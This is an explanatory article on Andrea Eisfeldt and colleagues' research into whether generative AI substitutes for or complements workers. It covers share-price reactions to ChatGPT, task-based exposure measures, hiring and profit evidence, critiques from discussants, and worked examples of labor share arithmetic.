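# Andrea Eisfeldt on whether generative AI substitutes for or complements workers

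## The question and the share-price result behind it

Andrea Eisfeldt is a professor of finance at the UCLA Anderson School of Management. She studies the relationship between financial markets and the macroeconomy (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). Since 2023, she has worked with Gregor Schubert, Bledi Taska and Miao Ben Zhang to study how the release of ChatGPT changed the share prices of American companies and what those changes imply for their workers.

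Eisfeldt asks an old question in labor economics about generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request: when a machine can do part of a group's work, do employers want fewer of those workers or more? AI *substitutes* for a group of workers if its arrival lowers demand for their labor, and *complements* them if it raises that demand. Both terms refer to demand for workers, which can move differently from demand for any one task. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) give the example of architects, whose work includes preparing maintenance manuals. A chatbot that drafts the manuals replaces the architect at that task, but it also frees hours for representing clients. If clients want more of that, demand for architects rises.

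A company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect from it, discounted for time and risk, and AI can raise those profits whether it substitutes for workers or complements them. A made-up company has sales of $100 million, wages of $60 million and other costs of $30 million, which leaves a profit of $10 million. If AI lets it do the same work with 5% fewer staff, wages fall to $57 million and profit rises to $13 million. If AI instead makes each employee so productive that it is profitable to expand, the company might hire 10% more people. Wages would then rise to $66 million, other costs to $33 million and sales to $112 million, for the same profit of $13 million. Investors should pay about the same for the shares in both cases, so they can't tell from the share price alone whether the staff shrank or grew.

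Both explanations work only if the company keeps some of the gain rather than losing it to higher pay or price competition. Eisfeldt and her co-authors assume that it does, and cite evidence that US employers have some power to set wages and that competition in US product markets has weakened.

### How the exposure measure works

The researchers compared companies by their *exposure*, the share of a job's or a firm's tasks that generative AI could make at least twice as fast at equal quality. Tasks that need extra software count as half a task.

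The raw material is O*NET, a US database that describes 923 occupations through 19,265 tasks, about 22 per occupation and usually a sentence each. The researchers gave every task, with its job title, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, along with two worked examples and a scoring rubric that Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had developed with OpenAI. The model returned a short explanation and one of these scores:

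- 1 if ChatGPT alone would at least halve the time the task takes. "Adjust sales scripts", a task of telemarketers, scored 1.
- 0.5 if ChatGPT alone would not do so, but software built on top of it could. Food service managers "review financial transactions", which scored 0.5.
- 0 if neither would help that much, or if quality would suffer. Connecting heating equipment scored 0, and so did mentoring new faculty.

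About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5. The rubric already specified what the technology could do, and the model only had to match task descriptions to it, so using a chatbot to score the tasks was not circular. Research assistants could have done the same matching more slowly. They did label a subsample, and their labels agreed closely with the model's. Repeated runs of the model agreed with each other more than the human labelers did.

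An occupation's exposure is the plain average of its task scores. A firm's exposure is the average over its occupations, weighted by how many of its people work in each:

firm exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff in the occupation × exposure of the occupation)

The staffing shares come from Revelio Labs, a company that collects LinkedIn profiles and other résumés. They are for March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

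A hypothetical firm employs 60 support clerks and 40 repair technicians. Clerks have 20 tasks, of which 8 score 1, 6 score 0.5 and 6 score 0, so their exposure is (8 + 3) / 20 = 55%. Technicians also have 20 tasks, of which 1 scores 1, 2 score 0.5 and 17 score 0, so their exposure is (1 + 1) / 20 = 10%. The firm's exposure is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10% = 37%. If it had 40 clerks and 60 technicians instead, its exposure would be 28%.

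Those two results span much of the actual range. Across the 2,518 listed firms for which the researchers could compute it, average exposure is 35%, and four in five firms fall between 27% and 44%. Among the largest companies, IBM, Intuit and S&P Global rank near the top, while Starbucks, Walmart, UPS and Tesla rank near the bottom. Average exposure is 40% for white-collar occupations and 9% for blue-collar and service occupations. Exposure also rises with pay and is highest in work that calls for analysis. By contrast, computers mostly took over routine work, and industrial robots mostly took over manual work.

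The score records that a tool could halve the time a task takes, but not whether the employer then wants more or fewer people. Schubert made the same point when he presented the work at the Atlanta Fed's conference session *Research Spotlight 2* (2026). He said exposure means only that the technology has some potential use in a job, which could turn out well or badly for the worker.

### The two weeks after ChatGPT

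OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers measured returns from that day through December 14, ten trading days later, because the volume of Twitter posts about ChatGPT suggested that investors were still taking in the news. They sorted firms into fifths by exposure, weighting each firm by its market value. Then they computed the return on a portfolio that buys the top fifth and sells short the bottom fifth, which profits when the top fifth does better. They called this portfolio "Artificial Minus Human", or AMH.

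AMH earned 0.45% a day, or about 5% over eleven trading days. Part of that return could come from one group of shares being more sensitive to the market, so the researchers also computed the abnormal return, the part that market movements do not explain. It was 0.44% a day. Adjusting for five standard risk factors (the market, company size, valuation, profitability and investment) lowered it to 0.35%. All three estimates are more than three standard errors from zero.

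This is a relative return, meaning the gap between two groups of companies. It would be the same if one group had risen 5% while the other stood still, or if one had stood still while the other fell 5%. The result therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT made American companies as a whole more valuable. The market fell for most of the window: the S&P 500 rose about 3% on November 30, then lost about 2% by December 14. The groups are also closer in exposure than the names "Artificial" and "Human" suggest. Weighted by market value, exposure averages 44.5% in the top fifth and 26.1% in the bottom fifth, so even the "Human" firms could, on average, use the technology for about a quarter of their work.

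Companies full of office workers differ from companies full of cooks and drivers in many ways besides their exposure to AI, and the researchers spend much of the study trying to rule out those other differences. The gap does not appear just before or just after the window, and it did not reverse later. It remains when the researchers shorten the window to one week or extend it to three. Controlling for company size, valuation, profitability, labor intensity and tangible assets hardly changes it.

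The researchers worked hardest on the rival explanation that investors were buying companies that sell AI or whose products AI improves, and they tested it in several ways.

- **Within industries.** Industry accounts for only 31% of the variation in exposure between firms, which leaves a lot of room for comparing competitors with one another. Sorting firms into thirds inside each industry gave returns close to those from sorting all firms together, under two different industry classifications.
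- **Without technology firms.** Dropping the information sector and professional and technical services left a return of 0.38% a day after the five risk factors, against 0.35% with everyone included. Eisfeldt and Schubert (2024), in *AI and Finance*, accordingly describe an effect on companies in all industries.
- **Against product exposure.** The researchers built four measures of how much a firm's products stood to gain, from the text of annual reports, a Goldman Sachs list of likely beneficiaries and the share of staff with AI skills. Three of the four did predict higher returns. With all four in the regression, a firm one standard deviation higher in labor exposure (about 8 percentage points) still gained 1.4 percentage points more over the window, compared with 1.7 without them.

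These checks make it hard to attribute the gap to chipmakers and cloud companies. They don't show whether generative AI substitutes for workers or complements them, because saving on staff and getting more out of staff both depend on a firm's workforce, and a control for products cannot separate the two. The returns also all come from one event, so any other news in those eleven days that favored office-heavy firms over their competitors would look the same in the data.

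The effect was larger at firms with more data, judged by their annual reports or by how many of their staff manage data. The researchers' explanation is that a company needs its own records to train tools such as a customer-service bot, and a new competitor cannot easily copy those records.

### From no stand to substitution

Eisfeldt has changed her position on what the price gap means, though the gap has barely changed from draft to draft. The first version of *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a May 2023 working paper by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, reported daily returns more than 0.4% higher for firms with high exposure. They wrote that cash flow could rise because labor became cheaper or more productive, but that they "do not take a stand" on which was at work. They also reported exceptions that the later abstracts leave out. In real estate and rental, firms with higher exposure did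 significantly worse than their peers, which they thought might reflect the threat of new entrants.

In August 2023 BNN Bloomberg interpreted the result as being about job replacement, which the authors had not yet done, in an article headlined *AI study says stocks already pricing a job replacement premium*. Schubert's own comments in the article were about productivity. He said some traders had "implicitly or explicitly" judged that certain companies would put the technology to better use than others.

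By October the authors had moved in the same direction. In slides for an investors' seminar, Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2023) still said that AI could be either a substitute or a complement, and added the line "Evidence of substitutability". A full draft of November 18, 2023 by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2023) still opened with the share-price result. In March 2024 the paper was briefly titled *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*. In that version, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) now tried to distinguish substitution from complementarity by asking whether the tasks that AI could speed up were central or peripheral to a job.

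Eisfeldt and colleagues use their strongest wording in a later draft under the old title, where they call substitution "the main mechanism" behind the rise in firm value. That draft is also the source of the detailed figures above. Its cover still says March 2024, but its profit data run to the third quarter of that year. The newest version on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research is by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) and keeps the number and year of the first. Its abstract puts the AMH return at 5% over the two weeks and says, a little more mildly, that the evidence "supports" a substitution channel. The daily returns appear unchanged, since Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, an asset manager's summary of the three-author version, gives the same 0.45%, 0.44% and 0.35%.

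The firm-value study seems to be forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, one of the leading journals in the field. Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech, who moderated the Atlanta Fed session on May 19, 2026, said that one of the papers Schubert had presented was forthcoming there, but did not name it. Schubert had discussed the firm-value study and a newer one on how households use ChatGPT, and the older study is the more likely candidate. A listener asked whether cheaper work might create so much new demand that employers would need more people after all. Schubert answered that he takes no strong stance on that in his research.

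After the first draft, the authors added evidence on job advertisements, wages, profits and analysts' forecasts. The claim about substitution depends on that evidence, because they already had the share-price result in May 2023 and thought at the time that it was compatible with generative AI either substituting for workers or complementing them.

### What share prices have added since

Two studies from 2026 infer a company's exposure from how its shares move when people use more AI, without scoring tasks.

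Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, built a weekly index of growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than four hundred AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They then measured how strongly each share moved with the index after controlling for the market's own movement. The fifth of firms whose shares moved most positively with AI use went on to earn 0.604% a week more than the bottom fifth. In the five days around big model releases, the same kind of firm gained 1.7% more. Adjusting for standard risk factors reduced that gain to 0.9%, with weaker statistical support.

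Borri and his co-authors call their release results similar to Eisfeldt's. In both studies, investors marked some firms up against others when a new model came out, but the firms were largely different. When Borri and his co-authors translated their measure from firms to occupations, existing task-based scores explained less than 2% of the variation. Occupations heavy in analytical work, which score high on Eisfeldt's measure, scored lower on theirs, and occupations heavy in dealing with people scored higher. If investors in 2024 to 2026 had mainly been rewarding firms that could save on analysts, the pattern should have been the opposite.

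Early 2026 also brought a reversal for some of the likely winners of 2022. Chava recalled that when Anthropic and OpenAI released new tools in February and March, shares fell sharply at software companies with data assets that had once looked like an advantage. AI can speed up the work of a company's staff and also replace the product the company sells, and in those weeks investors evidently cared more about the product.

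The other study, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), connects share prices to hiring. It focuses on AI agents, models that carry out work in several steps by calling outside software. The researchers matched firms' share-price sensitivity to agent use with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed parent companies. Firms one standard deviation higher in that sensitivity had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the following six months, and 3.20% lower over nine. Sensitivity to AI use in general had no significant relation to posting growth once the researchers accounted for sensitivity to agent use.

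They then studied a single event, the release of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025, holding each firm's sensitivity to agent use at its value just before the release. Until then, sensitivity had no significant relation to posting growth. Over the next six months, posting growth was 4.73% lower for each additional standard deviation of sensitivity. Junior and mid-level jobs accounted for nearly all of the drop. Postings for senior jobs, postings that asked for the use of AI tools, and advertised wages showed no significant decline.

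This is better evidence for Eisfeldt's reading than another price jump would be. Firms whose shares do well when agents spread later advertise fewer jobs, as one would expect if investors were pricing in savings on labor. But this is a comparison between firms, and fewer advertisements need not mean fewer employees.

The same study also computed each firm's exposure from the Eloundou scores, which rest on the same rubric as Eisfeldt's measure, and the results are awkward for her method. With controls for industry and company characteristics, the scores did not predict which firms would cut postings after the Claude release. The link between sensitivity to agent use and posting growth also did not differ significantly between occupations with higher scores and the rest. The scores describe what a text chatbot could do in 2023, so they may be out of date. Alternatively, a list of tasks may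 be a poor guide to which jobs employers cut once software can do those tasks in sequence.

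## Why Eisfeldt reads the evidence as substitution

Eisfeldt and colleagues base their case for substitution on changes in profits, hiring and pay after ChatGPT came out. They argue that exposed firms became more profitable by spending less rather than selling more, and that these firms saved on workers whose central tasks AI could speed up.

### Higher profits without clearly higher revenue

The researchers checked whether stock analysts' earnings forecasts rose more at exposed firms. They compared each firm's monthly median forecasts from May to November 2022 with those from December 2022 to May 2023. For each additional standard deviation of exposure (about 8 percentage points), analysts raised their forecast of 2023 earnings by an extra 11 cents a share, or 2.6% of the average forecast. They also raised their forecasts of long-run earnings growth by about an extra 1 percentage point a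 year, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Forecasts of 2024 and 2025 earnings rose too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Actual profits moved the same way. The researchers measured these by gross profitability, which is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, divided by total assets. Between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2024, it rose by 0.13 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Average gross profitability was 5.8% a quarter, so the gain is about 2% of that average.

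Higher profits alone could mean that AI was either replacing workers or complementing them, but flat sales would suggest that firms were saving on staff rather than expanding. The researchers found no significant change in revenue, either in analysts' forecasts or in companies' accounts, and concluded that costs had fallen.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the revenue estimates are so imprecise that the test could easily have missed an expansion. The coefficient for 2023 implies that analysts raised revenue forecasts by about 4% of the previous year's revenue for each standard deviation of exposure, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −12% to +19%. At an unchanged profit margin, 4% more revenue would be more than enough to explain 2.6% more earnings.

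Gross profit is also an imperfect measure of labor savings. It leaves out most overheads, including head-office salaries, so it wouldn't reflect savings on a firm's own accountants and lawyers. Cheaper materials or freight would also raise it, just as cheaper labor would.

The researchers calculated how much the new forecasts should have raised share prices. They let earnings grow at the analysts' long-run rate until 2028, slowed the growth to 2% a year by 2037, and discounted everything at 12.3% a year. On those assumptions, one standard deviation more exposure adds 6.7% to a firm's value, about four times the 1.7% that investors added in the two weeks after the release. The two figures need not match, because analysts had until May 2023 to revise their forecasts and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, that March. But the 6.7% also relies on the 2024 and long-run forecasts, which are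 the less certain ones.

### Core and supplemental tasks

You can't tell from lower costs which workers a firm needs less, so the researchers looked for a way to predict which jobs AI would replace. They used a distinction from O*NET, the database behind the exposure scores. O*NET classifies a task as *core* to an occupation if its relevance score is above 67% and its importance rating is above 3, and all other tasks as *supplemental*. In the average occupation, about three-quarters of tasks are core.

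Correcting errors and inconsistencies in a text is a core task for proofreaders. If a chatbot does that more cheaply, a publisher has little reason to employ a proofreader. For architects, representing clients is a core task, while preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental one. Saving time on manuals could raise demand for architects, but if clients already have all the architecture they want, fewer architects are needed.

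The researchers therefore predicted that, at the same level of exposure, wages and demand for workers would fall more where the exposure came from core tasks. That prediction could be wrong. Writing code is a core task of programmers, and cheaper code could lead companies to order so much more of it that they need more programmers.

To test the prediction, they calculated how much of each occupation's exposure comes from supplemental tasks:

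supplemental share = sum of the scores of supplemental tasks / sum of the scores of all tasks

In the previous section's made-up example, the support clerks' task scores added up to 11. If 3 of those points come from supplemental tasks, the clerks' supplemental share is 3/11, or 27%. The repair technicians' scores added up to 2, so if 1 point comes from a supplemental task, their share is 50%. A firm's supplemental share is the average of its occupations' shares, weighted by each occupation's staff numbers times its exposure. The clerks contribute 33 of the firm's 37 points of exposure and the technicians 4, so the firm's share is (33 × 27% + 4 × 50%) / 37, or about 30%.

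### Hiring, employment and pay

New technologies usually take years to change hiring. The researchers argue that ChatGPT could work faster because companies noticed it at once. The share of S&P 500 firms that mentioned generative AI on their earnings calls rose from under 5% to 27% in the first quarter after the release. In their 2025 slides, Eisfeldt and colleagues add that a firm with one standard deviation more exposure was 6.7 percentage points more likely to mention it. These mentions don't show that firms were using the technology, but a firm may stop hiring for a job as soon as it expects to need fewer people in it.

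The table gives the change after ChatGPT's release for one standard deviation more exposure, which is 21 percentage points for occupations. The last column gives the estimate for an occupation or firm whose exposure comes only from core tasks.

| Outcome | Data | Average effect | Core tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings, by occupation | Lightcast job ads, January 2022 to August 2023 | −8% | −14% |
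| Job postings, comparing occupations within the same firm and month | Same, listed firms only | −14% | −21% |
| Hourly wages, by occupation | Census Current Population Survey, January 2022 to October 2023 | −0.5%, not significant | −1.4% |
| Firms' postings for highly exposed jobs | Lightcast job ads, January 2022 to August 2023 | −11% | −24% |
| Firms' employment in highly exposed jobs | LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs, January 2022 to December 2023 | −0.6%, significant only at the 10% level | −3.2% |

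"Highly exposed" jobs are those in the top third of occupations by exposure. The wage estimates control for workers' age, sex, race, education and experience. Only the core-task estimate is statistically significant. The average wage drop across exposed occupations is too small to distinguish from zero, although the study's introduction lists lower wages among its findings.

The evidence is strongest for job postings. Employment moved much less, partly because a firm's staff changes slowly. The average firm in the data advertised 159 highly exposed jobs a month and employed 3,936 people in such jobs. An 11% cut in postings is about 17 fewer advertisements a month. Even if each meant one fewer hire, the monthly loss would be only 0.4% of the existing staff. The researchers' own example is also a hiring freeze. In May 2023 IBM, the most exposed of the hundred largest companies, announced that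 it would stop hiring for 7,800 jobs that AI could replace.

Postings for exposed jobs can also fall without total postings falling. Schubert said at the Atlanta Fed session in 2026 that exposed firms might be hiring more people for roles that did not exist before, and that most researchers had so far found fairly small effects on employment.

**What the supplemental share changes.** The researchers estimated how the link between exposure and postings depends on where the exposure comes from:

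slope for postings = −0.672 + 1.059 × supplemental share

At a share of zero, the slope is −0.672, which gives the 14% drop in the table. At the average share of 23%, it is −0.43, or a 9% drop. It reaches zero at a share of 63%, and at a share of 100% it is +0.387, or an 8% rise. Slightly more than one in ten exposed occupations have a share above 63%, so the data include some occupations where the slope is positive.

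The researchers read the positive slope as evidence that AI complements those workers, but it doesn't mean that employers wanted more of them. The same regression has a separate, negative term for the supplemental share, −0.258. For an occupation exposed only through supplemental tasks, the full estimate is −0.258 + 0.387 × exposure, relative to an occupation with almost no exposure, all of it through core tasks. That estimate is negative until exposure reaches 67%, and nine in ten occupations have an exposure below 53%. Among occupations exposed only through supplemental tasks, more exposure therefore went with a smaller relative loss of postings, but few had enough exposure for a relative gain.

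Many technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, cut back in 2023 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Those cutbacks alone could have lowered postings for exposed occupations. The researchers therefore compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm that cut all its hiring equally would not affect the result. With this comparison, the drop in postings for exposed occupations was 14% instead of 8%.

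This deals with the worry that struggling firms happened to employ exposed workers. It doesn't rule out that firms everywhere wanted fewer programmers or office staff for another reason, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic, because that change would also show up inside each firm. A related objection is that 2022 was an unusually strong year for hiring and so makes a poor baseline. This is easier to dismiss, because Eisfeldt and colleagues also found 8% fewer postings in an earlier draft that started the data in January 2019.

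### Returns and profits at core-exposed firms

The last step connects hiring to share prices. If savings on labor made exposed firms more valuable, investors should have rewarded exposure most where it came from core tasks, and the researchers found that they did. One standard deviation more exposure raised a firm's return over the event window by 1.7 percentage points on average, and by 3.0 points if the exposure came only from core tasks. When exposure came only from core tasks, the rise in forecast 2023 earnings was also 75% larger, and the rise in gross profitability was more than three times as large.

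These differences don't establish substitution by themselves. AI that speeds up core tasks probably raises workers' productivity more than AI that speeds up side tasks does, and a firm that used the gain to expand would also become more valuable. The fall in job postings favors savings over expansion, so reading the returns as evidence of substitution depends on the hiring data.

Olivier Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, noticed a problem at the other end of the scale. The estimated link between exposure and returns is:

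slope for firm value = 0.380 − 1.937 × supplemental share

If all exposure comes from supplemental tasks, the case that is supposed to represent complementarity, the slope is −1.56, so more exposure would make a firm less valuable. The same arithmetic gives negative slopes for forecast earnings and gross profitability. But AI that makes workers more productive should help their employer, and Dessaint called the result "not easy to understand".

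Part of the answer is that a typical firm's supplemental share is nowhere near 100%. Firms employ people in many occupations, so the share varies much less across firms than across occupations. Four in five firms have a share between 13% and 29%, and a share of 100% is almost twelve standard deviations above the average. Dessaint's figure of −1.56 comes from extending a straight line far beyond the data.

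A weaker version of his objection still holds, because the slope for firm value turns negative at a share of only 20%, and the median firm has 19%. The next table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure at shares that firms actually have.

| Outcome | Share of 13% (10th percentile) | Share of 19% (median) | Share of 29% (90th percentile) | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
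| Return over the event window | +0.9 points | +0.1 points | −1.4 points | 20% |
| Forecast 2023 earnings per share | +$0.15 | +$0.13 | +$0.09 | 52% |
| Forecast long-run earnings growth | +0.7 points | +0.3 points | −0.3 points | 24% |
| Gross profitability | +0.22 points | +0.11 points | −0.09 points | 25% |
| Postings for highly exposed jobs | −15% | −12% | −5% | 38% |
| Employment in highly exposed jobs | −1.7% | −1.0% | +0.2% | 28% |

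The estimates therefore imply that more exposure lowered the return for nearly half of firms. This is hard to reconcile with complementarity, but it is also a problem for substitution. At a share of 25%, for example, firms with more exposure still advertised fewer exposed jobs, yet their stock returns were lower. If savings on labor explained the returns, these firms should have gained at least a little.

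The exact positions of the crossing points are very uncertain because they come from imprecise estimates and a straight-line model. The percentiles also count every firm equally, while the return regression gives large companies more weight. But the researchers' own core-only figures for firms, a 3.0-point return and a 24% drop in postings, call for the same caution. They describe firms with a supplemental share of zero, which is three standard deviations below the average, and few firms, if any, are like that.

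### Whether the measure favors substitution

Dessaint also asked whether the conclusion might be built into the definition of exposure. Exposure is defined by time saved, so it picks out tasks that a firm could do equally well with less labor, which is close to what substitution means. A tool that made a doctor's diagnoses more accurate but no faster would count as having zero exposure, although it might well raise demand for doctors. Dessaint saw no easy fix, since researchers have to define exposure before they can study its effects. He suggested finding a country where ChatGPT was not available to use as a comparison.

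The choice of measure matters across this field. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that datasets on firms' use of AI measure different things, such as whether firms invent the technology or merely use it, and can lead to different conclusions.

However, the definition doesn't guarantee a finding of substitution. Saving time can lead a firm to hire more people, and the same measure had a positive slope for postings where exposure came from supplemental tasks. The bias is more likely to come from leaving out uses of AI that don't mainly save time. Firms whose workers mainly use AI to do better work, or new kinds of work, count as having little exposure, so the study's method can't attribute any of their hiring to AI.

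Doing a task faster doesn't always make it cheaper either, and Dessaint asked whether AI costs less for the same output once a firm has paid for the software, the computing and the mistakes. Schubert has since looked at what companies told investors they were spending on generative AI, and he said at the Atlanta Fed that they most often mentioned outside vendors and consultants, computing hardware, their own AI models and data preparation. Gross profit leaves out much of that spending, so the rise in profitability can't show that the savings exceeded the cost.

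### What investors expected

Eisfeldt and her co-authors infer that investors expected substitution, but they have no direct evidence of it. They have no survey of why investors bought shares in exposed firms in December 2022, and analysts forecast earnings without saying whether they assumed a smaller staff. The later changes in hiring and profits are evidence of what firms did, which investors may not have foreseen.

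Investors may not have expected higher profits. Paul Whelan, who discussed the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues at a Hong Kong conference in 2025, pointed out that a share price can also rise because investors discount the same payouts less. They might do this if the shares now seem to protect them better against other risks. For example, someone who fears losing wages to AI might pay extra for shares that do well when AI advances.

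Whelan also cited work by Pástor and Veronesi, who showed that uncertainty about a firm's future profitability can raise its value because growth compounds. If profits are equally likely to grow at 0% or 10% a year for twenty years, they end up on average at 3.9 times today's level, compared with 2.7 times if they are certain to grow at 5% a year. ChatGPT plausibly made the future of exposed firms less certain, and in the first version of the study Eisfeldt and colleagues found that those firms' shares became more volatile around its release.

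The higher earnings forecasts suggest that expected profits did rise and that discount rates are not the whole explanation. Whelan recommended going further by studying analysts' beliefs about both cash flows and returns, and by testing the portfolio on more events, such as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek. He also advised the researchers to concede that the available data limit what anyone can say about new technologies and firm values.

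## What substitution would mean for shareholders, workers and the labor share

If generative AI substitutes for workers, some of the money that employers used to pay them can become profit. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that share prices rose at exposed firms while employers advertised fewer exposed jobs, and concluded that "firm owners benefitted relatively more than labor". They are more careful at the end of the study, writing that AI redistributes income "to the degree that" shareholders gain and affected workers lose. They don't take a view on whether that would be good or bad for society.

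The gains went to owners of exposed firms rather than to shareholders in general. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed fifth of firms gained 0.21% a day, adjusted for the market's movement, while the least exposed fifth lost 0.23%. Slightly more than half of the gap came from less exposed firms falling behind the market. Someone with an index fund owned both groups and gained little from the gap.

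The researchers also didn't measure the labor share, which is the fraction of value added that goes to workers. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Calculating the labor share requires each firm's value added and total pay, but their data cover job postings, headcounts, hourly wages and gross profit. Even firm-level labor shares wouldn't by themselves show the effect on the whole economy, because workers who lose jobs at exposed firms may find others elsewhere, and what firms spend on AI becomes wages and profit at the companies that supply it.

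### One firm before and after AI

A made-up firm has revenue of 100, buys inputs for 30, pays 50 in wages and keeps 20 as profit. Its value added is 70, so its labor share is 50/70, or 71%. Leaving aside taxes, interest and depreciation, value added consists of wages and profit:

labor share = wages / (wages + profit)

The labor share therefore falls whenever profit grows by a larger percentage than wages. The table shows what might happen if the firm spends 2 on AI.

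| Case | Revenue | Inputs, including AI | Wages | Profit | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Substitution | 100 | 32 | 40 | 28 | 59% |
| Complementarity | 112 | 35.6 | 55 | 21.4 | 72% |
| Complementarity with a smaller rise in wages | 112 | 35.6 | 52 | 24.4 | 68% |

Under substitution, the firm sells as much as before with less labor, and profit rises by 40%. Under complementarity, it sells 12% more and needs more labor. If wages rise to 55, they grow faster than profit and the labor share rises slightly. If they rise only to 52, workers still earn more than before, but profit grows by 22% and the labor share falls. A falling labor share therefore doesn't prove that AI substitutes for workers, or even that workers are worse off.

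### What lets shareholders keep the gain

In the substitution case the firm saves 8 after paying for AI, but that money may go to workers or customers instead of shareholders. If the firm has cut a fifth of its staff and the remaining workers win a 20% raise, wages come to 48, profit returns to 20, and the labor share returns to 71%. If competitors instead adopt the same AI and force the firm to cut its prices by 8%, revenue falls to 92 and profit returns to 20, so customers get the whole gain. The labor share still falls from 71% to 67%, even though shareholders gain nothing.

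Eisfeldt and her co-authors expect shareholders to keep at least part of the gain because employers have power over wages and sellers face weak competition. They drew both points from earlier studies and did not test whether exposed firms with more power over wages, or with fewer competitors, gained more.

They did test a third reason, which is that new entrants lack an established company's data. The researchers had GPT-3.5 read the business description in each firm's annual report and score the evidence of useful data from 0 to 3. They then estimated how the link between exposure and returns depends on that score:

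slope for firm value = −0.035 + 0.216 × data score

At a score of 0, exposure had no measurable effect on a firm's return. At a score of 1, the median, firms with one standard deviation more exposure had returns 1.4 points higher over the event window. At a score of 2, the difference was 3.1 points.

Investors seem to have valued data mainly at firms where AI could do a lot of the work. The regression's separate coefficient on the data score is −0.073, significant only at the 10% level. One more point on the score changed a firm's return by −0.073 + 0.216 × exposure, which is positive only if exposure is above 34%, close to the average.

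This supports the idea that data make AI more useful to a firm, but it's weaker evidence that data keep competitors out. Companies with a lot of data may also sell products that AI improves, and this regression doesn't control for that. The fall in software shares in early 2026, which hit companies with large data assets, suggests that any protection from competitors may not last.

Some evidence from Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, goes against the idea that firms need decades of company records to benefit from generative AI. Eisfeldt and Schubert describe a study by Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that more exposed Italian firms lost a lot of market value after the ban, with especially bad effects on small and newly established firms. The young firms had probably been benefiting from ChatGPT without such records.

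**How much of the potential gain investors priced in.** Eisfeldt and Schubert made a rough estimate of what generative AI could add to the value of US labor. They assumed that it could eventually make exposed work 50% more productive, and calculated for each occupation:

value per year = number of workers × annual wage × exposure × 50%

For 100,000 workers who each earn $60,000 and have an exposure of 40%, the formula gives $1.2 billion. Across all occupations, the total is about $1.4 trillion a year, of which $1.1 trillion comes from core tasks. The formula doesn't determine who would receive the money.

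The most exposed fifth of firms were worth about $10.2 trillion the day before ChatGPT's release, so their 5% relative gain amounts to roughly $500 billion. At the 12.3% discount rate and 2% long-run growth that the firm-value study uses, $500 billion is the present value of about $50 billion a year, only 4% of the $1.4 trillion. The comparison is rough because much of the exposed work is done outside these firms and the 5% is a gain relative to other companies. Still, investors seem to have expected that firms would realize little of the potential soon, or that most of it would go to someone else. In a later summary, Eisfeldt and Schubert wrote that the first price changes probably reflected only a fraction of the value that AI would eventually create.

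### Employees who own shares

Some workers are also shareholders because their employers pay them partly in shares or stock options. Before ChatGPT existed, Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2022) estimated in *Human Capitalists* how much equity pay US manufacturing companies granted between 1960 and 2019, and how this pay affects the measured labor share.

Official pay statistics miss most equity pay. Tax rules treat much of it as capital gains rather than wages, and employees typically wait five years or more to receive it. In tax data for 2008 to 2017, income from the main taxable kind of stock option averaged $55 billion a year across the entire economy. The researchers estimate that manufacturers alone granted about $100 billion a year in equity over the same period. They based this estimate on the shares that listed companies must set aside for employees and disclose to regulators.

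In the most recent decade of the data, equity made up 36% of high-skilled workers' pay. Their wages fell from 17% of value added in the 1980s to 11%. If those wages are only 64% of their pay, their total pay is about 17% of value added, so including equity removes nearly all of the decline. For manufacturing workers as a whole, it removes 32% of the decline in the labor share since the 1980s. *Employee or Capitalist*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research, points out that the rest of the decline is real and fell mainly on people who earn only wages.

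The same correction could matter for AI. Suppose the made-up firm had no equity pay before AI, and in the substitution case gives employees shares worth 5 out of its profit of 28. Its labor share is 59% if only wages count, but (40 + 5) / 68, or 66%, if the shares count too. The hourly wages in the firm-value study also probably exclude equity, so they could overstate the loss of income for exposed workers who receive equity.

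However, Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan estimate that 98% of equity pay replaced wages rather than adding to them. Eric Zwick of the University of Chicago, who discussed the study at a conference, similarly wrote in *Discussion of "Human Capitalists"* (2022) that stock pay looks more like payment for what workers produce than like something they win by bargaining. Employees gave up cash for these shares and took on the risk that the price would fall.

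**Skilled workers and earlier technology.** *Human Capitalists* also estimates the elasticity of substitution between physical capital, such as machinery, and workers of different skill levels. This is roughly the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to that worker's pay. The estimates are 0.66 for high-skilled workers and 1.28 for low-skilled workers. So if capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to pay, firms' spending on capital falls by about 3.5% relative to their spending on high-skilled labor, but rises by about 3% relative to their spending on low-skilled labor.

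Economists call an elasticity below 1 complementarity. Here it means that cheaper capital favored skilled workers over other workers, but it doesn't prove that demand for skilled workers rose, because it describes how firms divide their spending. The result depends on counting equity as pay. With wages alone, the estimate for skilled workers was above 1, which would have suggested that capital was replacing them.

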